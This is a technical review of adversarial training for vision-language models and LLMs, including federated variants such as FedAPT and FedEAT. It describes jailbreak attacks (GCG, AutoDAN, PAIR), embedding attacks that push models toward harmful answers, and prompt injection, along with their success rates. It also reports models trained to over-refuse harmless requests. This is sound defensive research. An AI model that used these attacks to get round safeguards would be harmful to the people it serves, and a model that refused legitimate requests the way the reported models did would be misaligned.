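The cheapest version computes the attacks only once. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, call it AdvPT:

1. Run PGD-10 on every training image with a budget of 8/255. The attack pushes the image's embedding away from the original embedding and needs no labels.
2. Store the embeddings of the attacked images and discard the image encoder.
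3. Train 32 text vectors so that each stored embedding is closest to the text of its correct class.

*NAP-Tuning* (2025) describes AdvPT's goal as making the correct text as similar as possible to the attacked image. AdvPT uses a cross-entropy loss, which also pushes the texts of wrong classes away from the image.

If one forward pass of the image encoder takes F units of compute, attacking an image takes 20F and embedding the result takes another F. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on most data sets. AdvPT does the 21F of work only once per image, whereas repeating the attack in every epoch would take 2,100F. At 512 16-bit numbers per image, the stored embeddings of 1,000 images take up about 1 MB, and a client could reuse them in every round.

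The saving depends on a weak attacker, who Zhang and colleagues assume knows both encoders but not the learned prompt. Under this assumption, AdvPT withstood attacks considerably better than CLIP with hand-written prompts on eight data sets. In a federation, however, every client receives the prompt, and an attacker who has it can target the new class boundaries, which the stored images were not made to attack.

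APT (2024) generates new adversarial images at every training step, using the current prompt. Like AdvPT, it trains only text vectors. According to *MoAPT* (2025), these vectors form a learnable context next to the class name in both methods. With K attack steps, APT needs (2K + 1)F of compute in the image encoder, since the final update needs no backward pass through it. For three attack steps that is 7F, compared with 9F for training the whole encoder, so freezing the backbone saves about as little compute as it does with LoRA.

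The text encoder needs more compute and memory as the number of classes grows, because it has to process every class name once per update and keep the activations for the backward pass. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, measured 2.4 GB of memory for APT on a set of texture photographs with a few dozen classes and 11.5 GB on ImageNet. A client that trains with only ten class names avoids most of this extra compute and memory.

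FAP trains prompts for both encoders and generates the text prompts from the visual ones, so training adjusts the two together. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced it on the grounds that a hand-written text describes what a picture shows but not the perturbation. Its loss keeps an image's similarities to the class texts the same whether or not the image is attacked, while encouraging the clean and attacked image features to differ. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, FAP needed 19.8 GB and 11.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for APT. The gap per pass is probably larger, because on ImageNet FAP usually trains for 10 passes and APT for 50.

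#### Classes that the training data lacks

Chen and colleagues also found that prompt training can make a model less robust on classes it has not seen. They trained on half the classes of each of 11 data sets, with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. All methods started from TeCoA, a version of CLIP with an adversarially trained image encoder. The table gives averages under PGD-100 with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

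| Method | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, robust | New classes, clean | New classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA with hand-written prompts | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| FAP | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| ADAPT with visual prompts | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

APT nearly doubled robust accuracy on the seen classes but reduced it by a third on new ones. On satellite images, robust accuracy on new classes fell from 22.36% to 5.33%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, features that happen to separate the training classes under attack but are useless for other classes.

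ADAPT addresses the shortcuts by training additional "decoy" prompts to pick them up. It then pushes the real prompt's average text embedding towards a right angle with the decoy's, and keeps the real prompt's embeddings close to those of the hand-written text. The last term mattered most, and without it robust accuracy on new classes fell from 15.65% to 12.54%. Even with it, the text-only version of ADAPT stayed slightly below TeCoA without prompt training. On ImageNet, ADAPT needed 27.5 GB, more than twice as much as APT.

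If each client in a federation holds ten of 1,000 classes, the other 990 are new to it. Chen and colleagues' experiments were centralised, but they give a reason to expect problems with those 990 classes when clients train prompts locally. The hand-written text could be a useful anchor there, because every client can embed it without communication.

### How FedAPT works

Zhai and colleagues designed FedAPT for the mismatch between a client's own few classes and the many that the shared model must defend. It gives each client a summary of the other clients' text embeddings, which they call the beacon, and uses it to generate visual prompts. A round goes like this:

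1. Each client downloads the text prompts P, the weights of a prompt generator and the beacon B.
2. The generator turns the text prompts into visual prompts, which join the image patches inside the image encoder.
3. The client runs PGD on its images, with both kinds of prompts in place.
4. It updates the text prompts and the generator on the attacked images. Both encoders stay frozen.
5. It uploads the new text prompts, the generator and its own contribution to the beacon.
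6. The server averages the prompts and generators, giving every client the same weight, and updates the beacon.

#### The beacon

With b<sub>k</sub> for the contribution of client k and E for the number of clients in the round, the server computes

$$B_t = \beta B_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, \frac{1}{E} \sum_{k=1}^{E} b_k .$$

With β = 0.9, the beacon moves a tenth of the way towards the new average in each round. It starts from the embeddings of plain texts such as "a photo of a cat".

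Zhai and colleagues describe b<sub>k</sub> as an embedding of the client's class names, but the formula may not match this description. It takes the last m vectors of a sequence containing the class name followed by the prompt, and the prompt is also m vectors long. Read literally, the formula selects only the client's learned prompt, which the client uploads anyway. If the client instead takes these vectors from inside the text encoder, they already contain information from the class name that precedes them.

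#### The generator

The generator uses cross-attention, an operation that compares a set of queries with a set of keys and returns a weighted average of the corresponding values. The queries are the beacon and some learned vectors Q. The keys and values come from the text prompts through two trainable matrices:

$$\tilde{P} = h\left( \mathrm{softmax}\left( \frac{(B \oplus Q)\,(P W_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} \right) P W_V \right).$$

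Here ⊕ joins the beacon and Q, d is the length of a key, and h is a small layer that converts 512-number vectors into the 768-number vectors that the image encoder uses.

This design limits what the beacon can pass on. FedAPT uses two prompt vectors in each of eight transformer blocks, so the attention layer has only two values to average. Its four heads work on separate parts of the vectors. For each query, the beacon can change only how each head divides its weight between the two values, for example from 70% and 30% to 50% each, so it cannot add tiger features to the visual prompt of a client with no tigers in its data.

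All eight blocks share one generator. In a test with 20 classes per client, average robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 29.44% with the shared generator and 28.82% with a separate generator for each block. A difference this small could be due to chance, but sharing also cuts the generator's upload to an eighth.

#### What clients upload

Zhai and colleagues give no figures for time, memory or traffic, but the upload size can be estimated from the stated dimensions. The text prompts contain 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 numbers. The generator's two matrices have 262,144 entries each and its final layer has 393,216, so the generator makes up about 99% of the upload. Each round, a client would send about 0.93 million numbers, or 1.9 MB at 16 bits, compared with 170 MB for all of ViT-B. Over 30 rounds, that comes to about 56 MB.

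Averaging the parts separately causes the same kind of error as with LoRA. The visual prompts depend on the product of P and W<sub>V</sub>, and the average of the clients' products generally differs from the product of the averages. Zhai and colleagues do not measure this difference.

With three attack steps, a training step takes 8F of compute in the image encoder, because the update has to backpropagate through the encoder to reach the visual prompts. In the main experiment a client had only 80 images, so the phone in the earlier examples would need about 10 seconds per round at peak speed, or 5 minutes for all 30 rounds. FedAPT's short training time in this test is due more to the small data sets than to the method itself.

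### Results of FedAPT

The main experiment used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet among 100 clients, giving each client 10 classes that no other client had. Each client had 8 images per class, and all clients took part in each of the 30 rounds. Training used three-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. Zhai and colleagues then tested the model on ImageNet and on 14 data sets it had not trained on.

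The baselines are federated versions of existing methods. APT-V trains only visual prompts, APT-VLI trains text and visual prompts independently, and APT-VLJ links the two. FedTPG trains a generator that produces text prompts from class names. DI is an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

| Method | ImageNet, PGD-100 | 14 unseen data sets, PGD-100 | 14 unseen data sets, DI | 14 unseen data sets, CW |
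|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 15.85% | 16.87% | 21.03% | 4.97% |
| APT-V | 19.60% | 21.24% | 24.28% | 6.93% |
| APT-VLI | 15.31% | 17.17% | 22.08% | 3.45% |
| APT-VLJ | 18.81% | 18.59% | 22.91% | 5.02% |
| FedTPG | 15.47% | 15.62% | 19.95% | 4.29% |
| FedAPT | 28.36% | 27.84% | 30.32% | 16.92% |

FedAPT led under every attack, by 6.6 points under PGD-100 and 10.0 under CW on the unseen data sets. The two methods that train only text prompts had the lowest averages under PGD-100, as expected if they cannot change how far an attack shifts the image embedding. Results varied widely between data sets. FedAPT's robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 71.36% on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, but 6.57% on pictures of aircraft models. Its lead over the best baseline was 17.5 points on pet photographs but only 0.02 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

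The beacon accounts for less than half of the lead. On the ten unseen data sets other than variants of ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy by 3.17 points on average, while FedAPT led APT-V by about 7.5. The rest must come from the generator and how it links the two kinds of prompts. The methods used the same number of prompt vectors but different numbers of trainable parameters, and APT-V trains only about 12,000. Extra parameters alone don't fully explain the lead, though, since FedTPG also trains a generator and had the lowest average under PGD-100.

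Zhai and colleagues also varied the number of ImageNet classes per client. FedAPT's lead over the baselines was 5.11 points with 5 classes, 8.75 with 10, 6.89 with 20, 3.48 with 50 and 0.7 with 100. When one client held all 1,000 classes, FedAPT did about as well as APT-V and APT-VLI or slightly worse. This fits the idea that the method makes up for missing classes, but the number of clients also fell from 200 to one and each client's share of the images grew, so the test does not isolate the effect of the classes.

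A client using CLIP could defend against classes it lacks more simply, by adding their names to its class list. An attack needs a text embedding to push the image towards, and the client can compute one from any class name. A client with images of leopards but not tigers could add "tiger", and PGD would then push its leopard images towards the tiger embedding. The text encoder would need more memory, and the client would still have no tiger images to train on. Zhai and colleagues do not include this baseline, so it is unclear whether clients need the beacon or just a longer list of names.

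#### The small budget and the drop under CW

The budget of 1/255 is a harder test than it looks, because on these large images it allows almost the same Euclidean distance as 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. Still, an attacker could use a larger budget. When Zhai and colleagues raised it to 2/255 and 3/255, robust accuracy fell for every method, and FedAPT's average lead shrank from 7.61 points to 7.41 and then 5.47.

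FedAPT's robust accuracy was two fifths lower under CW than under PGD-100, and APT's was more than two thirds lower. PGD-100 may have missed many successful attacks. The attacks may also have had different limits. Zhai and colleagues report a budget of 1/255 for all three, but they took their CW settings from Torchattacks, a software library whose standard CW attack penalises Euclidean distance and does not limit the change to each pixel. If they ran it unchanged, the CW column does not measure robustness at 1/255.

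Chen and colleagues found much smaller drops at a fixed budget of 4/255. On new classes in ten data sets, FAP's robust accuracy was 14.98% under PGD, 13.32% under CW and 12.19% under AutoAttack. FedAPT has no AutoAttack result, and adding one would be the most useful addition to its evaluation.

#### What the beacon reveals

Sharing embeddings keeps a client's images private but may reveal which classes it has. CLIP's text encoder is public, so a server that receives the embedding of a single class name can compare it with the embeddings of candidate names and pick the closest. An average of ten embeddings is harder to decode, but its 512 numbers may well be enough to identify the ten names in a list of 1,000. A hospital's class names could be diagnoses, and the fact that it treats a rare disease may be confidential.

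Other clients learn much less than the server, because with 100 clients each contribution is only a hundredth of the average that the server mixes into the beacon in a round. Encryption that reveals only the sum of the contributions could hide individual ones from the server too, since the beacon needs only the average. FedAPT's description includes no such protection, and Zhai and colleagues did not test how much a server could recover. If clients contribute only their learned prompts, the beacon reveals nothing beyond what the ordinary upload reveals.

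### Why FAP scores 12% in one paper and 22% in another

Two papers from 2026 report the robust accuracy of FAP on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues give 12.06%, whereas Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, give 22.33%. The settings behind the two numbers differ in almost every respect:

| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
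|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 4/255 | 1/255 |
| Attack steps in the test | 100 | 10 |
| Attack steps in training | 3 | 2 |
| Passes over the training data | 10 | 5 |
| Image encoder at the start | TeCoA, adversarially trained | apparently ordinary CLIP |
| Clean accuracy of FAP | 40.32% | 55.15% |
| Robust accuracy of FAP | 12.06% | 22.33% |

The number of attack steps in the test seems to matter little. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained FAP for ten passes on 16 images per class, and it scored 22.90% when tested with 100 steps instead of 10.

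The perturbation budget matters far more. Both papers also train FAP on 16 images from each of half the classes and test it at 1/255 with PGD-100. On those ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues report 43.61% robust accuracy and Liu and colleagues report 25.83%. At the same budget, the paper with the lower headline number has the higher score by almost 18 points. On the classes left out of training, the scores are 41.90% and 21.57%.

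Most of this remaining gap probably comes from the image encoder. In Chen and colleagues' test, TeCoA with hand-written prompts had 40.75% robust accuracy on the first group of classes, and FAP added less than 3 points. Prompt training helped more on specialised data. Averaged over all 11 data sets, it raised robust accuracy on seen classes from 40.07% to 57.27%. A prompt-tuning result is therefore hard to interpret without the same encoder's score before tuning. Zhai and colleagues describe their encoder only as a frozen CLIP model and give no such score.

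Comparisons between federated and centralised training have the same problem. APT reached 43.42% on half of the ImageNet classes in Chen and colleagues' centralised test at 1/255, and 15.85% on all of them in FedAPT's federated test. The encoders, the number of classes and the amount of data also differ between the two tests, so the 28-point difference can't be attributed to federation alone.

Attacks can also differ in strength within one paper. Liu and colleagues propose CLBP, in which text embeddings generate visual prompts and the resulting image features adjust the text prompt for each image. CLBP then combines its predictions for 32 randomly altered versions of the image, as some test-time defences in the same comparison do. Trained on 16 images per class, it reached an average robust accuracy of 65.08% under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 34.61% for FAP.

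Random changes to the input can weaken PGD, because a gradient computed on one set of random versions may not suit the next. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that averages the gradient over four random draws. On the texture photographs, CLBP's robust accuracy fell from 57.57% in the main test to 19.28% under this attack. On Caltech101, it fell from 92.01% to 60.37%. Both results are below FAP's scores of 31.33% and 67.33% under ordinary PGD-100. Averaging would not strengthen the attack on FAP, which does not randomise its inputs. In a separate test with both methods trained only on ImageNet, CLBP stayed ahead, scoring 28.72% on textures under the averaging attack compared with FAP's 16.49% under PGD-10.

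## Perturbing embeddings to train language models

The attacks on CLIP all make small changes to pixel values, but discrete tokens can't be changed in a directly equivalent way. A client can attack a language model during training either by searching through replacement tokens, which is slow, or by perturbing the tokens' embeddings.

### The cost of searching over tokens

Many attacks on language models add a short string of tokens to a prompt. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, so the attacker uses it to shortlist swaps, runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

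In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation R2D2 needs. R2D2 is an earlier method that trains language models on adversarial attacks. Each attack takes five rounds of 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes, while PGD with ten steps takes 20. On one data-centre GPU, an R2D2 update with 32 attacks took 1,567.8 seconds, or 49 seconds per attack. At that speed, the full run of 2,000 updates would take 36 days.

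Token search still takes a lot of compute in 2026. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based searches take about one GPU-minute per text. They used another language model to rewrite the attack up to 240 times per text, and training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. Both the attacking model and the model that judged the results were commercial services, so a hospital using this method on its own records would be sending those records to an outside company.

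The added strings can be short. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training against strings of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, but it still describes adversarial training of language models as often impractical because token attacks take so much computation.

### Gradient ascent on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a small vector δ<sub>i</sub> to the embedding E(v<sub>i</sub>) of each token v<sub>i</sub>:

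$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The loss changes smoothly with these vectors, so PGD works as it does on pixels. The attack has a target. For a harmful request x, the training data contain a refusal y and the beginning of a harmful answer ŷ, and each step makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta\left(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^{t}\right)\right).$$

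The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then updates the model on the loss

$$-\log p_\theta\left(y \mid E(x)+\delta\right) + \log p_\theta\left(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta\right) - \log p_\theta\left(y_u \mid x_u\right),$$

with a weight for each term. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves the model's usefulness by training on ordinary requests x<sub>u</sub> and their answers y<sub>u</sub>. Because the second term can fall without limit, the training program nearly switches it off below a threshold. In early trials, models that pushed it too far stopped answering harmless requests.

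A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with its original version p<sub>0</sub> on the unattacked prompt and minimises

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \quad h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)} .$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of refusing are e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as in the original model. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

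For models with 7 billion parameters, the budget was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. If two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41, about 28 times a budget of 0.05. Training therefore includes no token swaps this large, so any protection against them has to come from generalisation.

The cost comparison looks like this:

| Method | Attacks per update | Updates | Passes per attack | Total passes | Time per update |
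|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 32 | 2,000 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 | 1,567.8 s |
| CAT | 8 | 780 | 20 | 234,000 | 3.2 s |
| CAPO | 64 | 360 | 20 | 552,960 | 3.2 s |

The reported 299-fold reduction in computation is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's; for CAT, the ratio is 708. Only a factor of 128.5 comes from using less computation per attack, and the rest comes from training on fewer attacks. CAT attacked 6,240 prompts over the whole run, compared with 64,000 for R2D2.

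At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT takes about 42 minutes. Only about one text in eight is a harmful request, so ten attack steps roughly double the number of passes. When a client attacks every text, ten steps multiply the work by 11. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained only adapters and stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, so 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB.

The harmful requests CAT trains on come from a public collection, so in a federation the server could run this training alone. The clients' private data would be needed only if the attacks had to resemble their own texts.

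### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the trained models withstood attacks made of real text. They used a token search (GCG), a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts (AutoDAN), and a method that has another language model rewrite the request (PAIR). They ran each attack on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

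| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
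| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

These gains depended on the embedding attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma on the same CAPO loss without it, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Adversarial training protected models much less reliably against rewritten requests than against token search. PAIR succeeded against Phi-3-mini as often after CAT as before, and against Mistral-7B almost as often.

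A single attack step may be enough. One-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate against Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps, but it also reduced general ability slightly more. With LoRA, using one step instead of ten would reduce the computation for each attacked text from 22F to 4F. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested one-step training on only one model and against only one attack, and single-step training of image classifiers can collapse suddenly.

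They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace text attacks in testing.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing too many requests. R2D2 made Zephyr refuse more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". Zephyr answered when the same request began with "Could you please", and it also answered some harmful requests phrased this way. It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in its training examples.

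Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. CAT lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by at most 3.6 points. Fu and Wang (2026) instead measured the quality of written answers in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They had a language model compare each answer with an older model's and counted how often it preferred the new answer, correcting for length.

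| Model | GCG success, before CAT | After | PAIR success, before CAT | After | Win rate, before CAT | After | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 988 s |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 933 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 934 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 905 s |
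| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 801 s |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 336 s |

CAT took less than 17 minutes per model and made every model harder to attack, but the answers became much worse. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. A federation that adapts a model to be useful to its members could lose more from CAT than it gains.

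### Whether the protection carries over to text

*MixAT* (2025) applies a stricter test that counts a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds. By this measure, a published Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT failed on 70% of requests, compared with 100% for the undefended model. PAIR alone succeeded on 42.5%, far above the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues had reported for Zephyr. The CAT-trained model answered only 50.8% of requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

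*MixAT* combines text and embedding attacks. A language model first rewords the harmful request in persuasive ways, which takes little compute, and PGD then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded text. Training Zephyr-7B on these attacks lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded to 15%, and the model answered 74% of XSTest requests. The combination worked far better than either kind of attack alone, and training on the reworded requests without embedding attacks left the rate at 77.5%. On Llama-3-8B, however, the combined method cut the share of XSTest requests answered from 98% to 40%.

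#### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical explanation of why robustness in embedding space might protect against changed inputs. They study a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear functions. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem, and the attacker can move M of these by up to ρ. If the model trained against embedding changes of size ε, its error under attack is at most of order

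$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{a constant},$$

where the σ<sub>i</sub> are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller. With ε = 0.05, as in the experiments, ε⁴ is only about 0.000006, so it has a noticeable effect only if the smallest singular value is also close to 0.05. The theory also lets the attacker shift inputs continuously, whereas a token swap is a jump, which makes the result suggestive at best for real text.

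Fu and Wang used the formula to design ER-CAT, a variant of CAT that penalizes the spread of the singular values. Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, with somewhat weaker protection, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. ER-CAT also gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, which could by itself explain better answers. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference in their tests.

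#### A failure on prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or website that the model reads for a user. Chen and colleagues tried training against these attacks with perturbed embeddings and did not find it effective. Perturbed embeddings may imitate odd strings of tokens better than they imitate a whole new instruction.

Their training on text attacks worked much better. Together with a new loss, it reduced the average success rate of three attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10.5%, compared with 89.6% for the best earlier defence of this kind. Reusing the stored attacks to train a 27-billion-parameter model took 7 hours on eight GPUs and gave an average attack success rate of 9.2%. In a federation, the server could generate attacks on public texts once and send them to the clients, so the clients would not need to generate their own.

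### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to the model's internal features after one or more layers instead of to its embeddings. If the attack starts halfway through the network, the client can store the features at that point and run each attack step through only the second half, which reduces the computation per step from 2F to about F.

In *MixAT*, the results of latent adversarial training vary widely between versions. Zephyr-7B trained with one version answered 93.2% of XSTest, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. Another version lowered that rate to 52.5% but left the model with an MMLU score of 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On Llama-3-8B, a published latent-trained model resisted attacks better than CAT, with 40% of harmful requests succeeding compared with 82.5%, and answered more of XSTest, 63.6% compared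 with 48.4%.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the arithmetic needed for latent training by computing the attack on a pruned copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. The defence trains small low-rank changes to the internal features. The experiments cover language models that classify text, and the method still needs testing on models that write answers.

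### How FedEAT trains clients

*FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought embedding attacks into federated learning. Clients fine-tune a language model with LoRA on ordinary instructions and answers, without a collection of harmful requests. Local training works like the federated adversarial training of Zizzo and colleagues, except that the client attacks every text and perturbs embeddings instead of pixels. The client starts from a random perturbation, uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the correct answer, and then updates its parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed embeddings. With K ascent steps, an update takes 2(K+1)F of compute, as in any adversarial training of adapters.

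The printed objective contradicts this procedure. With z for the embeddings, it asks the client to minimise

$$L(f(z), y) - \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(z+\delta), y) .$$

Suppose the loss is 0.5 on the original text and 2 under attack. With λ = 0.5, the objective is −0.5. If the model becomes more vulnerable and its loss under attack rises to 4, the objective falls to −1.5, which counts as an improvement. The algorithm later in the paper minimises the loss under attack, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. The paper's update for the perturbation also limits the size of each step but not the total perturbation, so several steps could exceed the budget.

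### The geometric median

FedEAT's server replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' parameters w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>n</sub>. This limits the influence of a single extreme update. There is no direct formula for the point, so the server uses the Weiszfeld update, which repeatedly computes a weighted average:

$$w^{(t+1)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k / \|w_k - w^{(t)}\|}{\sum_k 1 / \|w_k - w^{(t)}\|} .$$

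A client's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. Take five clients with two parameters each, the last of them malicious. The ordinary average is (5, 5), far from all four honest clients. Starting from there, the weights are:

| Client | Parameters | Distance from (5, 5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 0) | 7.07 | 0.141 |
| Honest | (2, 0) | 5.83 | 0.171 |
| Honest | (0, 2) | 5.83 | 0.171 |
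| Honest | (2, 2) | 4.24 | 0.236 |
| Malicious | (21, 21) | 22.63 | 0.044 |

The malicious client now has 6% of the total weight instead of 20%, and the estimate moves to (2.28, 2.28). Further updates bring it to about (1.58, 1.58). The honest clients alone would give (1, 1), so the outlier still has some effect, but a more extreme value would not increase it. If the malicious client sent (1000, 1000), the geometric median would stay at (1.58, 1.58), while the average would jump to about (201, 201). An honest client with unusual data loses influence in the same way, which is a particular concern when adversarial training makes honest updates differ more from each other.

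### Results of FedEAT

Pang and colleagues tested four models on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), whether two questions mean the same (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong when an attack changes the text.

| Task | Model | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FedEAT | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, FedEAT |
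|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Gemma | 43.6% | 42.5% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| SST2 | Phi-3-mini | 43.6% | 43.6% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| SST2 | Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 30.4% | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| SST2 | Zephyr-7B | 21.3% | 22.6% | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| QQP | Gemma | 0% | 0% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| QQP | Phi-3-mini | 17.0% | 17.0% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| QQP | Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 4.5% | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| QQP | Zephyr-7B | 15.0% | 6.0% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
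| MNLI | Gemma | 0% | 0% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| MNLI | Phi-3-mini | 26.7% | 25.6% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| MNLI | Mistral-7B | 19.0% | 30.0% | 52.1% | 74.4% |
| MNLI | Zephyr-7B | 14.5% | 12.1% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| QNLI | Gemma | 0% | 0% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| QNLI | Phi-3-mini | 16.2% | 14.6% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| QNLI | Mistral-7B | 2.9% | 1.5% | 53.1% | 51.2% |
| QNLI | Zephyr-7B | 19.6% | 16.8% | 82.9% | 81.5% |

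Gemma answered "yes" to every question in those three tasks, so no change to the text could alter its answer. Its zeros therefore do not indicate robustness. Mistral's very low rates on QNLI may have a similar cause, because its clean accuracy there is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The next table averages results over the four tasks and reports FedEAT's two parts separately. The last two columns give estimates of robust accuracy, calculated by multiplying each task's clean accuracy by the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

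| Model | Attack success, FedAvg | Embedding attacks only | Geometric median only | FedEAT | Robust accuracy, FedAvg | Robust accuracy, FedEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.9% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.6% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 14.4% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

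Pang and colleagues claim "significantly better robustness" for FedEAT, but their results do not support this. The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 points on Zephyr and 0.7 on Phi-3-mini, and rose by 1.6 on Mistral. Most of Zephyr's improvement comes from a single task, QQP. Zephyr's accuracy on unaltered texts also fell, so its estimated robust accuracy barely changed. Mistral's robust accuracy rose by 5 points despite the higher attack success rate, because it answered many more unaltered texts correctly.

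The paper reports no repeated runs or significance tests. If a model answered 100 texts correctly in a task, chance alone would typically shift a success rate of 17.6% by about 4 points. The geometric median results also hint at the size of random differences. Using the geometric median alone changed the averages almost as much as the embedding attacks did, although there is no clear reason it would protect against altered texts when no clients are malicious. Some entries may also contain copying errors, since Gemma and Phi-3-mini have the same clean accuracy and attack success rate on SST2 with FedAvg.

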